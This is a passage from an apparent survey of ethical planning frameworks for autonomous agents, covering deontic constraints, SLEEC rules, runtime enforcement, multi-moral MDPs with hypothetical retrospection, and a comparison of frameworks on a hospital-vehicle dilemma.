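A norm states directly what an agent must or must not do, whereas an ethical rule attaches an ethical feature to a plan. For example, "When asked for an identity at the toll, present your own" is a norm, and "Presenting identity B is dishonest" is an ethical rule. Both can depend on conditions such as an emergency.

A planner can treat a norm as a hard constraint, which every acceptable plan must satisfy, or as a soft constraint, which plans should satisfy as far as possible. Soft goals with penalties are one way to write soft constraints. A hard constraint, like the prohibition on lying in the hospital dilemma, holds whatever the benefits of breaking it, but it may leave no acceptable plan.

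### One norm written in two ways

Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, compared two ways of handling a single norm. A simulated robot patrols the edge of a warehouse, which the planner represents as a grid, and it should avoid entering a cell where a person is standing. In one version the planner rejects every such move, and in the other it permits them but adds a penalty.

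In one layout, the route that avoids everybody takes 30 moves. If the robot has only 29, the prohibition rules out every plan, so the robot stays where it is, disturbing nobody but failing to patrol.

The version with a penalty for disturbing people completes the patrol, but its behaviour depends on the size of the penalty, which somebody has to choose. In an easy layout with a short detour, the robot walks around people only if the penalty exceeds 4. In the harder layout, the penalty has to exceed 8. With a penalty of 2, the robot walks into somebody's space in the easy layout even though it has time for the detour.

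Jones and Wray propose starting with the prohibition and relaxing it only when planning fails, by allowing the robot to disturb one more person. In the harder layout, the planner found a patrol this way in 3,913 decision cycles, compared with 14,654 with a cost of 9. If the planner keeps raising the limit by one person until it finds a plan, it disturbs as few people as the task allows. A lexicographic ordering with "disturbs a person" at the top has the same result. The prohibition is then no longer absolute, so the designer should relax it only if completing the patrol matters more than leaving people undisturbed.

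### Legal and ethical checks on data transfers

A company that recommends jobs has to move a user's personal data between servers, process it and return the result. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts some of these steps, and others raise ethical concerns such as bias. *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between three programs. A planner proposes plans, a legal checker rejects those that violate legal norms, which are hard constraints, and an ethical checker ranks the rest by ethical norms, which are soft constraints. Earlier work had put the legal norms into the preconditions of tasks and the ethical norms into their costs. Using separate programs allows different specialists to develop the legal and ethical rules.

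The planner is hierarchical. It starts with a task and repeatedly breaks it into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain, rather than searching for any sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For example, one rule breaks "move the data to the processing server through server 1" into two transfers, first to server 1 and then to the processing server. These rules make the search easier to control, but they also limit it. The planner cannot find a way of doing the task that respects privacy unless someone has written one.

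In the example, the planner chooses between two data sets, two servers for the outward route, two processes and two servers for the return route, so there are 16 plans. The legal checker examines each action in a plan and rejects the plan if any action is illegal. The user has not consented to the use of the second data set for recommendations, so the checker rejects the eight plans that use it, leaving eight.

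Checking each action separately can miss a duty to act. If the law required the company to delete the data after processing it, a plan without the deletion would be illegal even though every action in it was legal.

The ethical checker then ranks the eight plans by six norms. It combines the rankings with Copeland's rule, a voting method that gives a plan one point for each rival it beats on more norms than it loses on, and half a point for each rival it ties with overall. All eight plans tie on the amount and the sensitivity of the data, so only the other four norms affect the scores. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and the scores are calculated from the published ranks.

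| Plans | Servers used | Process | Region | Server safety | Efficiency | Bias | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 both ways | p1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | one of each | p1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 both ways | p2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 both ways | p1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 and 7 | one of each | p2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 both ways | p2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

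Plan 1 wins because it beats every other plan. Plans 2 and 5 tie against each other because each is better on two norms. Plan 2 ranks higher only because it beats plan 4, while plan 5 ties with plan 4. If the planner had not submitted plan 4, plans 2 and 5 would have four points each. How two plans rank can therefore depend on a third plan that nobody intends to use. This cannot happen when a planner compares ethical features lexicographically, because that comparison involves only those two plans.

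In *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025) put the criteria in a strict order, from technical safety at the top to using as little data as possible at the bottom. The checker compares plans lexicographically and uses voting only for criteria of equal importance.

In this architecture, the planner submits its lowest-cost plan to the legal checker, then the next lowest, and continues until it has enough legal plans. The ethical checker picks the best of these. In the experiments, the planner produced at most 16 plans, so a plan ranked seventeenth by cost could not be chosen, however good it was. ETHAN also cannot choose the best plan if its planner leaves it out. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that cost alone may be a poor way to select candidates, and suggest calling the checkers during planning as one solution.

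### How often the planner consults the checkers

Conditions can change while the agent carries out its plan. In one of the 2025 scenarios, the agent has loaded five items of a user's data when the user forbids it to take one of them out of the EU. The destination is outside the EU, so the planner switches to a different set of data. In another scenario, a server on the chosen route becomes unsafe, so the ethical checker selects a different route.

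Each change may require new checks, and the three programs may run on different servers. Hayashi and colleagues therefore compare three ways of organising the communication:

- In the default mode, the checkers ask the planner for the value of a fluent whenever they need it. The planner requests new checks after every action.
- In the subscription mode, each checker lists the fluents that affect its norms and keeps its own copy of them. After a successful action, the planner requests new checks only if one of these fluents has changed.
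- In the all-subscription mode, the checkers keep copies of every fluent. Nobody has to list the relevant ones, but almost every action leads to new checks.

They ran eight scenarios on a network of seven servers, with all three programs on one laptop. Four of the scenarios show the range of results:

| Scenario | Interactions: default | All-subscription | Subscription | CPU seconds: default | Subscription |
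|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 16,916 | 84 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| A server becomes unsafe | 32,760 | 121 | 43 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| The user withdraws one permission | 41,069 | 157 | 47 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| The user withdraws two permissions | 92,655 | 337 | 73 | 86.0 | 49.7 |

On average across the eight scenarios, the subscription mode used about half the computing time of the default mode and about a thousandth of the interactions. The all-subscription mode also avoided most interactions but saved almost no computing time. On a real network, if each interaction took 10 milliseconds, communication in the simplest scenario would take almost three minutes in the default mode and a quarter of a second in the subscription mode.

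In the subscription mode, a checker may judge plans by outdated information if its developer forgets to list a relevant fluent. The all-subscription mode avoids this risk. Computation is also still slow, taking nearly 50 seconds for a network of seven servers. The experiments measured only efficiency, not whether people would agree with the ethical checker's choices.

### Duties that arise from a breach

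A filter that rejects forbidden plans gives no guidance to an agent that is going to break a norm anyway, or already has. Many duties apply only in that situation. For example, a driver should not hit a parked car, but a driver who does should leave a note. Philosophers call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Such duties cause trouble in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the well-known "gentle murder" example, Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. Suppose Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to do it gently. In standard deontic logic, anything that follows from an obligation is also obligatory. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, so it follows that Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the norm against murdering him.

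Claßen and Delgrande (2020), in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, avoid this contradiction by using norms to rank actions. (The situation calculus is a logic for describing actions and their effects.) They write a norm as a conditional:

δ ⇒ γ

This means that an agent committed to the course of action δ ought to do γ. A norm without a condition applies whatever the agent does. In the example, the norms are "anything ⇒ do not murder" and "murder ⇒ murder gently". The ranking then works as follows:

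1. Actions that comply with every norm get rank 0, the best. Here, these are all the actions other than murder.
2. A norm stays in force for the next step only if its condition cannot occur while the agent complies with every norm. The second norm stays, because Smith cannot murder Jones and comply with the first.
3. Of the remaining actions, those that comply with the norms still in force get rank 1. This is the gentle murder.
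4. The process repeats until no norms are left. Any other murder gets rank 2.

An agent that plans by this ranking avoids murder if it can, and if it can't, it prefers to murder gently. Claßen and Delgrande note that a household robot might need norms with the same structure. For example, it should not touch a valuable antique vase, but if it must move the vase, it should do so gently.

Whole plans are compared by adding up the ranks of their actions. A program can compile this total into a number that grows with every bad action, which an ordinary planner can minimise. The sufficient conditions given for this compilation are easiest to meet when the norms mention no fluents, as in all the accompanying examples. A norm that applied only when `emergency` was true would need a separate check.

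Adding ranks has the same weakness as using significance levels as weights. Two gentle murders total 1 + 1 = 2, the same as one brutal murder, even though they kill two people instead of one. Ethical rules can avoid this weakness. If every murder gets the feature "kills" at rank 2 and a brutal one also gets "cruel" at rank 1, two gentle murders score (−2, 0) and one brutal murder scores (−1, −1), so the single murder is less bad. Ethical rules also avoid the original contradiction because they never derive an obligation to murder.

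### When earlier and later actions matter

Claßen and Delgrande also handle norms about the order of actions. Their example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. You ought to help your neighbour, and if you are going to help, you should tell them first. If you are not going to help, you should not tell them that you will. Their method gives these ranks to sequences of two actions:

| First action | Second action | Rank |
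|---|---|---|
| tell | help | 0 |
| anything except tell | help | 1 |
| anything except tell | anything except help | 1 |
| tell | anything except help | 2 |

The framework ranks the best and worst sequences correctly, but the two in the middle should not tie. Helping a neighbour without warning is surely better than not helping. They tie because only the norm against telling remains in force after the first step, so the duty to help no longer affects the ranking. "Before" and "after" also refer only to adjacent actions in this framework, so a vehicle that had to correct a lie it told at a toll would have to do so in its next action.

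Exceptions cause another problem. Suppose people should not eat with their hands unless they are eating pizza, in which case they should. Eating pizza by hand then gets rank 1, while eating something else with cutlery gets rank 0. The agent therefore avoids pizza, even though it could follow the norms by eating pizza by hand. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this and attribute it to the ranking method, which comes from reasoning about what is normal. An exception such as eating pizza by hand may be unusual without being wrong.

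### Rules with "unless"

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules include their own exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) lists legal rights, professional codes and ethical theories among the sources of such norms. Developers have to turn these norms into precise requirements and verify them before deploying an agent.

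A SLEEC rule has a default and any number of exceptions:

when C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) discuss a rule for a robot in a nursing home. When a user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If the user is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

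Troquard and colleagues translate such rules into ordinary logic. This requires a precise meaning for "unless", which is easy to misread. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she misses it when she is in Rome, but she might attend remotely. The sentence only settles what happens if she is elsewhere. In a SLEEC rule, the phrase "in which case" settles the rest. The rule about curtains becomes three statements:

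| Situation when the user asks | Obligation |
|---|---|
| dressed | open the curtains |
| undressed, not highly distressed | leave them closed and explain |
| undressed and highly distressed | open the curtains |

Exactly one row applies to each request, so this rule cannot require the robot both to open the curtains and to leave them closed. A logic program can derive the obligation from what the robot observes, and a planner can then find a plan that fulfils it.

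Philosophers, lawyers and people who know the setting work together to write these rules. They start from principles and from what the robot can do, draft a rule, and revise it until they have resolved the conflicts they find. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) apply this method to a care robot that has to give a patient medication. Respect for the patient's autonomy can conflict with preventing harm, and the urgency of the medication affects what the robot should do. The researchers use input from the people concerned to map the decision, then write rules with exceptions to match.

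A rule that requires or forbids conduct already contains the moral weighing. Someone has decided in advance whether privacy or distress matters more in this situation, so the nursing-home robot doesn't compare them. This makes the rule easy to check, but the decision doesn't carry over to other situations. The designer has to write separate exceptions for curtains, doors and cameras, whereas an ethical feature such as "exposes the user" would keep the same rank in all three.

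The conditions also have to be either true or false, so a slight difference in how a robot measures distress could reverse its obligation. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. They argue that this can help resolve ethical dilemmas, though someone still has to decide how the degrees of truth determine what the robot does.

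### Enforcing the rules while a robot works

Most work on SLEEC rules deals with writing and checking them before anyone uses the robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, a system that applies the rules while the robot is running. A monitor converts sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". An enforcer evaluates the rules and sends any obligation to the robot, which carries it out instead of its planned tasks. People can change the rules without reprogramming the robot.

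In the main scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes follow their exercise and diet programmes, subject to nine rules. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet. If their glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse.

The rule for training sessions has three exceptions. When the patient is not exercising, it works as follows:

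| Fewer repetitions than expected | Already encouraged | Physical problems from the exercises | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | show the next exercise after one minute |
| yes | no | either | encourage the patient |
| yes | yes | no | ask the patient how to proceed |
| yes | yes | yes | suspend the session and alert the nurse |

Because of the order of the exceptions, a patient who is hurt but has finished all the repetitions gets another exercise, and a patient who stops early because of an injury first gets encouragement to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session unnecessarily, and they say that the robot's ordinary program should handle severe problems. But a designer who reads "unless the user has physical issues" could easily assume that it applies to every injured patient. A separate rule for injuries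 would be safer if it took priority over the existing one.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 randomly generated situations, and the enforcer produced the expected obligation in all of them. The robot received the obligation an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and never more than 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the rules themselves took less than 2 milliseconds. In a test with artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, this evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. That should not matter much in practice, because a set of 40 rules with two clauses each took about 15 milliseconds. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the training rule on a real humanoid robot, although this prototype does not yet enforce time limits such as "within five minutes".

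These are good results for the program's speed and correctness, but they don't show that the robot behaved ethically, because the expected obligations came from the same rules. Encouraging an injured patient would count as a success if the rules required it. The evidence for the rules comes from interviews with four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. The researchers improved several rules and generally found them correct, but nurses and patients might have noticed different problems.

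The system also depends on the rules being complete. If no rule covers a situation, the robot continues with its task, however harmful that is. Two rules that apply at once can require incompatible actions. The designers can list pairs of incompatible actions, such as opening and closing the same door, and have a program look for situations in which the rules require both.

A rule enforced only during execution may also take effect too late. Suppose the hospital vehicle has a rule against presenting a false identity, and the toll accepts only identity B. If the planner does not take the rule into account, it may send the vehicle to the toll. The enforcer then blocks the lie, and the vehicle is stuck because the model has no operator for driving back. A planner with the rule as a hard constraint would have sent the vehicle down the side road. De Sanctis and colleagues leave the interaction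 between obligations and planning to future work.

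## Ethical planning under uncertain outcomes

In the hospital dilemma, identity B always opens the barrier and nobody notices the lie. Suppose instead that the toll operator notices one lie in ten, and in those cases still opens the barrier but issues a fine. The rule that attaches "fined" then applies only when the operator notices the lie, so the plan with the lie no longer has a single set of features. It is dishonest and prompt either way, but has a 10% chance of a fine.

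Simple repairs lead to bad results. If a plan gets every feature it could have, every car journey gets the feature "kills someone", because any journey can end in a fatal accident. Ignoring chances below some threshold avoids this, but somebody has to justify the threshold. A planner could also compare the expected number of times each feature occurs. With a lexicographic ordering, however, the smallest difference in the highest-ranked feature would decide between plans. If "kills someone" ranked highest and the highway added a one-in-a-billion risk of a fatal accident, the vehicle would take the side road even when this seriously delayed a patient.

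Jedwabny and Lindner avoid these questions in their frameworks by assuming that every action has one certain outcome. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker and colleagues drop this assumption. Their planner checks, for each possible outcome, whether the agent could have foreseen that another choice was better.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model for planning with uncertain outcomes. It has a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*. *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that step. The horizon *H* is the number of steps before the problem ends.

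A fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, because the best next step may depend on what has happened so far. The solution is instead a policy π, which specifies an action for every state and time. Its value is the expected total reward from that point on:

*V*^π(*s*, *t*) = Σ *P*(*s*, π(*s*, *t*), *s*′) [*R*(*s*, π(*s*, *t*), *s*′) + *V*^π(*s*′, *t* + 1)]

The sum runs over all states *s*′ that could come next.

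Kolker and colleagues use a dilemma discussed by the philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery arrives in two hours. In each hour of waiting he dies with probability 0.6, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

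If Hal steals the insulin, both of them live with probability 0.6. With probability 0.15 only Hal dies, with probability 0.15 only Carla dies, and with probability 0.1 both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility of stealing is:

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

Waiting for both hours has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Hal could also wait one hour and then steal if he is still alive, which comes to −6 + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. A planner that only maximises expected utility would therefore have him steal at once.

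### Several moral theories in one problem

The Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process replaces the single reward with any number of moral theories. It is the tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *s*₀, *H*, *M*, *C*, *L*⟩, in which *s*₀ is the initial state, *M* is a set of theories, *C* is a set of moral considerations and *L* ranks the theories.

A moral consideration is a source of morally relevant information, such as welfare or the law, and has five parts ⟨*W*, *J*, *Q*, ⪯, ≈⟩:

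- *W* is the set of values that the consideration can take, which Kolker and colleagues call moral worth. For welfare these are numbers. For a law they can be just "broken" and "not broken".
- *J* assigns one of these values to each step from one state to the next.
- *Q* combines the values of the possible outcomes with their probabilities. For welfare it takes the weighted average. For an absolute law it returns "broken" if any outcome with a probability above zero breaks the law.
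- ⪯ orders the values from worse to better.
- ≈ determines when two values are close enough for the algorithm to stop refining them.

The planner works backwards from the horizon, so *Q* must be additive in a broad sense, meaning that a better next step combined with a better future must always give a better whole. For a theory that needs more detail, *W* could include every possible state and its probability, but Kolker and colleagues warn that the amount of information would then grow exponentially.

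A theory consists of one or more considerations and a test for when one choice discredits another. The ranking *L* gives each theory a number. Lower numbers mean more important theories, which is the reverse of the ranks for ethical features. The ranking is called weak because two theories may share a number. A tie can mean that the people responsible for the system regard the two theories as equally important, or that they do not know which is right.

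### Looking back from each outcome

The planner compares policies by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed for decisions about risk. The agent imagines itself at the end of each possible future and asks whether its decision was flawed, given what it knew at the time. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) implemented this procedure for single actions, and the 2025 paper extends it to policies.

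Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. That defence isn't available to someone who takes the apple and faces the complaint that they passed up the holiday, so the procedure recommends the coin.

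For each policy π and each history *h* that it could produce, the program creates an argument that it was right to choose π, even though *h* was the result. An argument for π from history *h* attacks an argument for another policy π′ from history *h*′ if both of these conditions hold under some moral theory:

1. *h* turned out better than *h*′.
2. π had better prospects than π′ at the start.

The second condition protects reasonable gambles that turn out badly. An attack on a policy also does not count if the policy has better prospects than its rival under a higher-ranked theory.

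A policy's non-acceptability is the probability of the histories in which its argument faces an attack, summed over the theories. The planner selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If that value is above zero, the agent is in a moral dilemma, because in some possible future it could not defend its choice.

### The lost insulin, step by step

Suppose the theories are utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally, and the options are to wait for both hours or to steal at once.

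| Policy | History | Probability | Utility | Utilitarian attack | Attack from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives | 0.16 | 0 | no | no |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | yes | no |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.6 | −10 | yes | no |
| Steal | both live | 0.6 | 0 | no | yes |
| Steal | only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | no | yes |
| Steal | only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | no | yes |
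| Steal | both die | 0.1 | −20 | no | yes |

Under utilitarianism, stealing has the better prospects, so only the arguments for stealing can attack. The history in which both live is better than either history in which Hal dies waiting, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84. Under the ban, waiting has the better prospects and is better in every history, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1. Hal waits because waiting has the lower non-acceptability.

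A strict ranking changes the result by blocking attacks:

| Theories | Waiting | Stealing | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| utilitarianism first, then the ban | 0.84 | 0 | steal |
| the ban first, then utilitarianism | 0 | 1 | wait |
| equal rank | 0.84 | 1 | wait |

The printed formula for non-acceptability counts every attack separately. The three waiting histories attack each of the four stealing histories, so the formula gives stealing a score of 3 instead of the 1 in the paper's diagram. Waiting still wins, but this way of counting lets irrelevant details change the result. If the modeller divided the history in which both live into four, according to the weather, each part would attack the two deaths. Waiting would then score 4 × 0.84 = 3.36, which is higher than stealing's 3, so Hal would steal. Counting each attacked history once per theory avoids this.

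### What the planner chose and how fast

Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a larger version with 20 ten-minute steps. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance in each step without hers. Hal can go to Carla's house, with a 0.2 chance of arrest on the way, and search for the insulin. He can also leave money, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering her costs.

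Two theories consider only one person's welfare, Hal's or Carla's. A third forbids stealing absolutely, and a fourth permits it with compensation.

| Theories | Selected policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla first, then Hal | wait at home | 0 |
| Hal first, then Carla | steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the absolute ban equal | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and the ban without compensation equal, then Carla | steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

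The figures can be reconstructed from the probabilities. Hal gets as far as stealing only if he survives two steps and avoids arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then has 18 steps without insulin and dies with probability 0.85, and 0.128 × 0.85 gives the 0.109 in the first row. Kolker and colleagues suggest that this dilemma arises because Hal may steal and die anyway, but Carla's death fits the number and their definitions better. The absolute ban adds the full 0.128. The milder ban adds 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038, for the cases in which the money falls short. (The last row's total implies that Carla's theory had equal rank too, so the published ranking may be a misprint.)

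The ban has little effect on the verdict here because Hal usually dies before he can break it. In the two-hour version, he always completes the theft, so the ban determines the verdict. It is strange that a policy of stealing becomes easier to defend when the thief is more likely to die on the way.

A further version adds ordinary costs and the budget that limits positive moral loops. The planner chooses the policy within the budget that has the lowest non-acceptability, using cost to break ties. When the budget for obtaining the insulin was 18.5 steps and Carla's welfare was the only moral theory, it chose the policy within the budget that was best for Carla.

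The algorithm has two stages. The first searches forward from the initial state, guided by estimates of how well each consideration could turn out, and discards any policy that another policy Pareto-dominates. For example, it discards waiting an hour and then stealing, because this breaks the law just as stealing immediately does and has a lower expected utility. The second stage applies hypothetical retrospection to the remaining policies.

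On a 2020 laptop, each setting took between 44 and 59 milliseconds on average. The problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search still had to examine at least 243 of them. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, because the second stage compares the histories of every remaining policy and a policy can have exponentially many histories. They recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and suggest sampling histories at random for larger ones.

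### Uncertainty between moral theories

Ranking two theories equally to express doubt about which is right can favour an absolute prohibition. In the two-hour insulin case, the ban on stealing attacks every history in which Hal steals, so stealing scores 1 whatever good it does. Waiting scores at most 1 when utilitarianism is the only other theory. Hal would still have to wait even if stealing were certain to save him at no risk to Carla and waiting had a 0.99 probability of killing him.

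The 2023 paper gives an example with the same pattern, in which a student logs on to a university's automated library the night before a test. The library has data on which book all the other students borrowed, and recommending that book would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54. But the recommendation would use the other students' data without their consent, with a 0.05 chance that they would find out.

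If passing is worth 1 and discovery −1, recommending the book scores 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, so the library recommends it. If discovery is worth −5, the score falls to 0.29, just below the 0.3 for staying silent, so the library stays silent. If misusing data is instead absolutely forbidden and only passing has value, every outcome of recommending the book faces an attack, while staying silent faces one only if the student fails. The library therefore stays silent, and would even if the book guaranteed a pass.

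A weak ranking also cannot express degrees of confidence. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of the ban must either put one theory first or treat them as equals. Ecoffet and Lehman built a learning system that uses these degrees and gives each theory a limited supply of votes to use over time. Kolker and colleagues object that this system has difficulty comparing theories that score actions with theories that only permit or forbid them. Their own method can compare the two kinds, but they acknowledge that combining incompatible theories may produce a "worst of both worlds" solution.

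### The case for expected utility

Kolker and colleagues give several objections to maximising expected utility, including that it puts everything on a single scale. In Hansson's example, a holiday is clearly worth more than an apple, but nobody can say how many apples would be worth a holiday, and 1,001 apples are no more tempting than 1,000. They also cite Brundage's objections that consequentialist theories neglect obligations to friends and family, tend to favour majorities over minorities, and demand too much of individuals.

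A defender of maximizing expected utility can reply that hypothetical retrospection relies on expected utility too. If utilitarianism is the only theory, the two methods always select the same policy. No attack on the policy with the highest expected utility can succeed, since an attack must come from a policy with higher expected utility. Every policy with lower expected utility faces an attack, because its worst history must be worse than the best history of the best policy. The arguments therefore change only the explanation for the choice, and assigning utilities remains difficult.

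The 2023 paper divides utilities into classes to avoid a single scale, so that any utility in a higher class outweighs everything below it. The holiday is in a higher class than the apple, so any chance of winning it, however small, outweighs even a free apple every day for life. Kolker and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify and that "expected utility clearly has a part to play".

The objection to a single scale is still a good one when several theories are involved. There is no natural way to convert an absolute ban into an amount of welfare, and the planner can use both without doing so. However, it handles equal ranks arbitrarily, so a designer who can defend a set of utilities may reasonably prefer to use them.

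### Morality as a constraint on reward

Another approach keeps the task and the ethics separate. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, define an ethically compliant autonomous system as a triple ⟨*D*, *E*, ρ⟩. *D* is a model of the task, such as an MDP, and *E* contains the information needed for the ethical judgement. The moral principle ρ classifies each policy as moral or immoral. The system then solves:

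maximise *V*^π subject to ρ(π)

They propose three simplified versions of ethical theories:

| Theory | What the designer supplies | Which policies are moral |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | a list of forbidden states | those with no chance of entering a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | duties, penalties for neglecting them, and a tolerance | those whose expected total penalty is within the tolerance |
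| Virtue ethics | recorded behaviour of a moral exemplar | those that only copy what the exemplar did in the same state |

All three can be written as linear constraints on how often the system takes each action in each state, so ordinary linear programming can find the best moral policy without listing histories.

In driving simulations, Svegliato and colleagues measured the "price of morality", the percentage of value lost by following an ethical principle. Forbidding speeds above the limit led to a loss of 15% to 20% on three trips. Also forbidding normal speed among many pedestrians raised the loss to 21% to 28%. Under prima facie duties, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 reduced the loss on one trip from 17% to 7%. Copying an exemplar who avoided highways and crowded places led to a loss of as much as 94%.

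They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a vehicle follow a set of moral requirements, first by specifying duties and penalties and then by editing the reward. With duties and penalties, every policy met the requirements, and the work took 24 minutes on average. With reward edits, most policies were either immoral or needlessly slow, and the work took 45 minutes. The sample is small, but the difference is large and supports keeping ethics out of the reward.

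Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein also argue, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, that earlier systems could not guarantee ethical behaviour because they mixed moral and task rewards. However, mixing the rewards can still allow a guarantee in some cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a method that sets the weight of the moral reward so that the best policy overall is also the best one morally, while interfering with the task as little as possible. The guarantee applies once the agent has learned a policy close enough to the best one.

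Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also use constraints, but in a learning system. They express the constraint in a logic of obligation and improve a policy step by step while keeping to the constraint. Their method reaches a local maximum, so a better permissible policy may exist.

If the task is to keep Hal alive and a stolen dose is a forbidden state, a compliant system has him wait, which gives him a 0.16 chance of survival. If theft instead carries a penalty of 1 and the tolerance is 0.5, the best policy is to steal with probability 0.5. Kolker and colleagues exclude randomized policies because an ethical decision arguably should not be random.

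Their main objection is that a constraint may rule out every policy, whereas hypothetical retrospection always finds the least objectionable one. This is a serious problem for the version with forbidden states, because almost any useful action has some tiny chance of leading to one. A designer can use duties with a tolerance instead, but the 2023 paper points out that the right threshold is debatable, and that one that rises with an action's benefits soon becomes an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

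A defender of the constraint can reply that it is useful to learn that no moral policy exists. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers then reconsider the system's moral implications, and change the task model or the ethical information only if they judge this to be safe. If a planner always returns a plan, people might not notice that every option was bad unless somebody checks the plan's non-acceptability. This is a convincing reason to prefer the constraint before deployment, but much less so once Hal needs insulin, because refusing to choose then has the same effect as waiting.

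Kolker and colleagues also object that a compliant system uses a single moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues allow several principles to be combined into one, which a policy satisfies only if it satisfies each of them. This handles disagreement between stakeholders when some policy is acceptable to everyone, but each added principle makes it more likely that no policy satisfies them all.

Kolker and colleagues' objection to compliant systems also applies to the version of their own planner that includes costs. A compliant system maximises performance within a limit on moral failings, whereas their planner minimises moral failings within a limit on cost. If no policy reaches the goal within the budget, their planner has nothing to return either, and they assume that at least one such policy exists.

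## The frameworks compared on one dilemma and by formal properties

Ethical planning frameworks can give different verdicts on a plan even when they start from the same facts. These differences are easy to trace in the hospital dilemma because it has only three plans: the side road, the highway with a fine and the highway with a lie. If roadworks close the side road, both remaining plans have a fault. If identity A is also refused at the toll, the only plan left is the highway with a lie.

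### Eight frameworks, three plans

The totals for summed utility come from the talk by Jedwabny and colleagues. All the other results below are new calculations from the frameworks' definitions, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The five fluents and seven operators are those of the original model, except that roadworks remove `go(house, sideroute)` and a refusal of identity A removes `present_toll_id(A)`.
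- The ethical rules are the original three, with "dishonest" ranked above "fined" and "fined" above "prompt".
- For ordered principle violations, as in ETHAN, lying is the worst violation, then incurring a fine, then delaying the passengers. The external planner proposes every plan and labels each one correctly.
- In the tests of Lindner and colleagues, `has_fine` and `lied` are bad facts with the talk's utilities of −6 and −2. Actions have a utility of 0.
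- The temporal values are G ¬lied, G ¬has_fine and F(at = highway), in that order. Reaching the hospital is compulsory.
- The hard prohibition forbids `lied = true`, and the planner takes the permissible plan with the highest utility.

| Framework | All three plans possible | Side road closed | Only the lie possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed utility | lie | lie | lie |
| Ethical rules | side road | fine | lie |
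| Ordered principle violations | side road | fine | lie |
| Do no harm | side road | nothing permissible | nothing permissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | all permissible | both permissible | lie |
| Double effect | all permissible | both permissible | lie |
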